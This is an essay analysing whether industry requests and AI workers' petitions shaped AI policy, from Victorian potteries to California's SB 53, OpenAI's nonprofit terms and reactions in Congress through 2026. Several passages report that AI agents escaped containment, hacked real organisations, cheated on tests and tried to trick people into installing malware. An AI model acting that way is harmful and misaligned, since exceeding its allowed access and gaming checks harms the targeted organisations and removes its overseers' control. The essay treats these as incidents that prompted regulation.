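Meta has also backed state laws that would make Apple's and Google's app stores check users' ages. These laws may protect children, but Apple and Google would do much of the checking. Zuckerberg was less welcoming of Europe's broad rules for large platforms. In January 2025 he complained that Europe had an ever-increasing number of laws "institutionalizing censorship" and said he would work with President Trump to resist foreign governments that pressed American companies to censor more.

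Zuckerberg may have meant what he wrote in 2019. But no general federal law followed, so Facebook's request can't have reduced the harms he described, and nobody can test whether the company would have accepted the burden of complying with one.

### Which requests led to rules that worked

| Industry | What it asked for | Who paid | Did the harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potteries | A law on child labour that covered every firm | Owners and poor families | Yes for long hours and heat, much less for lead |
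| Large meatpackers | Inspection at public expense, extended to small rivals | Taxpayers, small packers and probably consumers | Probably, but the Act's own effect is unclear |
| CFC producers | A worldwide limit on growth, with no separate US rule | Users of CFCs and richer countries' taxpayers | Yes |
| Facebook | Common standards across states and countries | Nobody, since Congress passed no general law | No general federal rule to judge |

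All four industries wanted a uniform rule. That alone doesn't make a request suspect, because careful companies need their rivals bound too. It matters more whether the company would accept a strict uniform rule. In the two clearest successes, the potters and the CFC makers got stricter rules than they had wanted. Parliament insisted on the half-time system, and governments agreed to halve CFC use when the industry had offered only to limit growth. The requests were still useful, because an industry that has asked for a law can't easily claim that any law would ruin it.

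The companies also needed a reason to prefer a law to further delay. American CFC makers faced the prospect of a national rule, and the meatpackers were losing sales. Facebook was also under pressure, but it could stay profitable while Congress argued. The potters are a partial exception. A commission had described the evils of their trade twenty years earlier, but no law for the trade followed, so they could reasonably have expected to be left alone again.

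Inspectors could check fairly easily whether companies followed the successful rules. They could find out how old a child was and when he went home, and they had relatively few CFC factories to monitor. A limit on how an AI company uses a model inside its own offices would be much harder to check.

Both industries also found substitutes. The potters bought better stoves and kept selling plates, and DuPont sold different refrigerants, often at higher prices. A company that slows down its AI research has no obvious substitute to sell in the meantime. It could earn more from its existing models, but if the danger is the speed of research, the rule has to take away the advantage the company is competing for. AI companies may therefore hold out much longer than the potters did against a strict version of the rule they asked for.

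These cases, like the scientists' campaigns, are well known, so they can't show how often such requests succeed. The potters' case shows that companies can correctly recognize that they need a law but misjudge what they can afford.

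## Have AI workers' appeals changed policy?

Some of AI workers' earlier appeals influenced a California statute and the way OpenAI is governed. *Pacing the Frontier* has had less time to take effect. Four months after its release, it had received a good deal of attention in Congress but had not led to a federal law. The Staffordshire pottery owners, who asked for stronger measures, got a law about two years after asking for one.

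### How to judge influence

A policy that follows an appeal may have had other causes, so timing alone can't establish influence. Timing can rule influence out, though, because a petition can't change a vote that has already happened. It is better evidence when an official credits an appeal or repeats an unusual argument from it, because that official has probably at least read it. What would have happened without the appeal is hardest to judge, since a legislator who quotes the workers might have voted for the bill anyway.

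An official's silence about a petition is only weak evidence that it had no influence. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the petition did or did not influence the official, and that the official would mention it 30% of the time if it had and 5% of the time if it had not, because it was convenient to quote. A mention would then raise the reader's estimate of the chance of influence from 50% to about 86%, but silence would lower it only to about 42%.

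### California's two bills

On 9 September 2024, AI company staff published a letter backing SB 1047, California's bill on the safety of the largest models. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113 signatories when the letter was released, 37 of them at companies that opposed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 current and former employees, including Rob Keele, head of legal at xAI.

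The signatories wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. As the people who would have to do the testing, they were better placed than outsiders to say that it was possible.

The letter came after the legislature had passed the bill, so it could only influence Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill on 29 September. Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), had written on 23 August, days before the final votes. They accused OpenAI of choosing to "fearmonger and offer excuses" and contrasted it with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes.

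Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention the workers. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he promised to keep working on legislation.

He signed SB 53 exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The new law uses a computing threshold from SB 1047, 10^26 operations, so his complaint about targeting large models can't have been decisive. The two bills differ much more in strictness. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, undergo outside audits and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53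 mainly requires them to publish and follow their own plans for managing such risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 version, calls it "a light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for the plans.

The staff's influence is easiest to see in the whistleblower rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs that Assembly committee, said in 2024 that complaints from company insiders had led her to help add whistleblower protections to SB 1047, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

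After the veto, those whistleblower protections returned in SB 53, whose March 2025 version contained little else except a plan for a public computing cluster. The bill's sponsors, three advocacy groups, argued that AI researchers would probably be the first to know of a danger, that company contracts might stop them from reporting it, and that dangerous behaviour at an AI company "might not today be illegal" (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 53* (2025)). Workers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made the same case in "Right to Warn" in June 2024. The committee listed no staff group among the bill's supporters, so the workers' argument seems to have reached the legislature through the advocacy groups. In December 2025, organisations defending whistleblowers told Congress that AI insiders had "helped push forward" state safeguards (*Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*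 (2025)). These organisations wanted to protect the state laws, so they had a reason to overstate the insiders' role.

The rest of SB 53 has other origins. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, added transparency rules the next month. His announcement on the California State Senate site quotes the group's finding that AI companies' own reports showed "concerning capability jumps". The bill's co-sponsor Encode AI said the new rules would turn the largest developers' voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic, one of those developers, endorsed the bill in September, as KQED reported in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

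Opposition to the bill also followed the transparency rules. The Senate committee had received no opposition by its April hearing, and the full Senate passed the bill 37 to 0. By mid-July, two industry groups opposed it, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups wanted amendments.

The working group had recommended protection for all employees, contractors and third parties. Wiener accepted narrower terms while bargaining with industry in the final weeks, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. California would probably have passed some transparency law in 2025 even if no AI worker had signed anything. But that law might well have lacked the whistleblower section, which mostly helps the workers' colleagues to speak, or included it in a different form.

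California revived more of SB 1047 in 2026. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither bill includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Newsom signed both within weeks of the summer's petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, but the petition did not prompt the introduction of AB 1405, which was already before the Assembly in April 2025, more than a year before the petition had any signatures.

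### OpenAI's nonprofit

The clearest result of a workers' appeal came from officials who could act under existing law. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. In April 2025 about ten former employees, together with Nobel laureates, law professors and nonprofits, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. State attorneys general supervise charities, so these two could take OpenAI to court if it gave away what the charity owned. Page Hedley, who later co-founded Guidelight, helped organise the appeal.

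About two weeks later, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. In October 2025, the two offices conditionally agreed not to oppose a revised plan.

| What the former staff and their allies wanted to keep | The terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Control by the nonprofit | Kept. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. |
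| A duty to put the mission before profit | Kept for decisions on safety and security. On other matters directors may weigh shareholders' interests. |
| Limits on investors' profits | Dropped. Investors hold ordinary shares. |
| The nonprofit's claim to any artificial general intelligence | Dropped. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company. |
| A board independent of the business | Weak. Nearly the same people sit on both boards. |

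The conditions also keep a safety committee under the nonprofit, with the power to stop a model's release. Public officials negotiated this restraint and can go to court over it, which is more than the July signatories had obtained by December 2026. But it binds only OpenAI and does not limit how fast the company may do research.

The former employees deserve only part of the credit. Both attorneys general had begun questioning OpenAI in 2024, dozens of California nonprofits were pressing for an investigation, and Musk was suing to block the change. Taylor did not mention former staff. But they were unusually useful witnesses, since some had joined OpenAI because of promises it was about to drop. They probably strengthened a case that officials were already building. As with atomic energy in 1946 and biology in 1974, the officials already had power over the organisation they wanted to restrain.

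### Washington after the July statement

The White House was hearing about pacing from chief executives as well as workers. On 29 July, a day after the statement came out, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked with administration officials about the need to pace AI, Axios reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, so if an official later repeated its arguments, it would be hard to tell whether the statement or company lobbying had influenced them.

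Ted Lieu quickly linked the statement to his "kill switch" bill, but the first organised response in the House concerned AI security incidents instead. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the internet three times and hacked three real organisations, the first in April. On 10 August twenty-nine lawmakers, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to explain how their systems had escaped, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The *Oversight Letter to Anthropic Regarding Security Incidents* (2026), from Casar's office, called for hearings and for federal guardrails "to prevent incidents like this one".

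The closest response to the workers' request came from state legislators. On 3 September, the five lead sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", with outside parties to verify it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues wrote that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

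That phrase is very close to the wording of the July request, and the legislators share the workers' view that one company can't solve the problem. But they don't mention the petition. They cite reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They may have borrowed the petition's wording but come to see the problem as urgent because of these incidents.

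Bores and the other legislators asked the companies to act because AI was moving faster than governments could. The workers had instead gone to the government because they thought the companies were trapped. The legislators wrote that an agreement among the companies would not replace laws. Such an agreement would also face the problems the workers had wanted a government to solve, including the lack of any penalty for leaving and the risk of an antitrust suit.

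### One resignation

Congress reacted much more strongly to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September than to earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Rozen reported for Reuters two days later that the response was broader and included lawmakers who don't often take a strong line on AI. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, who had called for urgent action within three days. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Several members proposed a select committee on AI.

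More than 1,300 people had signed the July statement, so the number of signatories can't explain the difference. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left, and he said plainly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic researchers Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed him under their own names. The July signatories had agreed, with their employers' approval, on seven careful sentences about tools. That wording brought many people together, but it probably also made the statement easier to ignore.

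A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

The best case for a direct effect on legislation is a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. LaCasse reports that people who knew about the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. But according to Rozen, Thune had said in July that he had already spent "quite a while" on it. The resignation can't have started work that was already under way weeks earlier, though it may have made the senators hurry or given them a better way to explain why they were doing it.

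Lieu also used the opportunity to promote his kill switch bill again, and Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte used it to promote the FRONTIER Act, which they had introduced in July. On 9 September OpenAI wrote to congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation.

Local government responded too. Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October as the council considered a package of AI bills. He was due to testify alongside representatives of some of the biggest AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Unlike signing an online appeal, testifying could let a former employee answer the companies' witnesses in public.

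### The president's answer

The appeals had the least effect on the people with the most power to act. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that Trump said on 10 September that the danger the two Anthropic researchers described did not concern him. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for the companies to slow down together, Trump wrote in a post that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He was evidently replying to the chief executives, and he seems to have found their support for regulation suspicious.

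The House speaker, Mike Johnson, told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and he planned no action before a six-week recess lasting until after the election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, seemed to doubt that Congress would pass a law. "Did we balance a budget?" he asked. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (ABC News, 2026, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*).

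On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and the administration later set deadlines for it. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

The accord includes SpaceX, which owns xAI, while the petition's first-day list of signatories had nobody who worked there. A limit on research is worth little unless somebody can check it, and the accord's auditors could become part of a system for pacing, which gives the July signatories part of one tool. But the accord sets no such limit, it is American rather than international, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

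In the autumn, Trump moved from denying the danger of AI to accepting a small role for government. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. By then he had also heard from security officials, chief executives and candidates who were campaigning on AI, and he did not publicly link the change to the workers.

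### Did the hacking incidents do it?

Another possible explanation is that officials reacted to AI systems breaking into other companies' computers and would have done so if no employee had signed anything. A lot of evidence supports it. The House Democrats' August letters were about the break-ins, and so was the investigation of OpenAI that Senator Josh Hawley opened in September. Solender reports that when Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill for federal monitoring of AI systems, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. OpenAI also linked its push for mandatory rules to its own agents' behaviour.

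The timing, though, suggests that the incidents aren't a complete explanation. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July. Lawmakers questioned the companies in August, but the rush of demands for new laws came only in the week after Coxon resigned, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Members of Congress are usually away in August, which explains some of the delay. But the House was also in recess the week so many of them spoke out, so they didn't need to be in Washington to do it.

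The same timing gives less reason to credit the petition. In the nearly six weeks between its release and the resignation, few federal officials publicly took up its request. If the petition had influenced Congress by itself, more of the effect should have appeared in August.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon found that officials act when a problem they can't ignore, a proposal that is ready and a favourable political mood come together, and that advocates often keep a proposal for years while waiting for such a moment. The break-ins gave Congress a concrete problem, and Coxon and his colleagues told it that people inside the companies thought the problem could become far worse. Lieu, Hawley and Thune already had proposals. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, told the Associated Press that "we never do anything until we have a holy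 heck moment", which is roughly Kingdon's point.

The two influences also led officials to ask for different things. People worried about the break-ins mostly wanted investigations, testing and a kill switch, which would help contain a particular model. A pause on advanced AI, like the one Sanders proposed, addresses the workers' fear that AI research will accelerate out of control. If nobody inside the companies had spoken out, Congress would probably still have discussed containment in 2026, but it would have had much less reason to discuss the speed of AI research.

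The petition's own contribution was probably to the language of the debate. Amodei called both his autumn essays *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the state legislators used almost the same words. Even this influence is uncertain, because Altman says OpenAI helped write the petition. Some of the wording may have started with company executives and come back to them as a demand from their employees.

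### What has changed by December 2026

The results look quite different for the companies, the public debate, voluntary promises and law.

| | What changed | Link to the workers' appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Company conduct | OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some training and releases. | Plausible. Staff were pressing for restraint, but so were safety tests and the incidents. |
| Public debate | Members of both parties called for AI laws, and some for a pause. | Strong for Coxon's resignation, weak for the July petition. |
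| Voluntary promises | Six companies agreed to hire auditors. | None visible. |
| State action | California protected some whistleblowers. Two attorneys general set terms for OpenAI. | Strong for the whistleblower rules, partial for OpenAI. |
| Federal law | None passed. | None. |

VandeHei and Allen relay a late-November report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Amodei confirmed some of this in his 30 November essay, writing that Anthropic had pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models. Managers who share their researchers' fears may not have needed persuading. Still, a company can change its schedule in a week, and its staff can raise the subject every day, so one would expect workers to influence company conduct first.

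No federal law requires an AI company to slow its research, wait before using a new model or prepare to do either. VandeHei and Allen described the situation on 2 December as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The summer's restrictions on frontier models began before the petition. In August the administration gave a handful of companies an outline of its voluntary framework for reviewing new models. LaCasse reports that in September more than two dozen advocates were still asking the administration to publish the details, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain them.

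The July signatories' request didn't need a law, since an administration could support work on pacing tools with a budget, a team of engineers and some diplomats. By early December the closest thing to such support was the White House's hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help the two countries trust each other, but it gives neither a way to check how fast the other's research is going.

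Other governments have also been active on AI, but with no visible connection to the petition, which was addressed to Washington. After the break-ins, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models, The Next Web reported in October. In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. On 30 November Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Hassabis was backing a government's proposal rather than asking for one, and he had not been among the leading names on the July statement.

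The midterm elections in November changed the prospects for a federal law more than anything the workers did. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Before the election, Joe Morelle, a New York congressman, had told Solender that AI should be one of the next Congress's top priorities, and his party's leaders had discussed a select committee with the power to demand documents and testimony. Sanders said afterwards that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). An analysis in the publication Transformer found that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but still concluded that a strong federal law was much more likely than before.

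Such a law would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. The bills in committee lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
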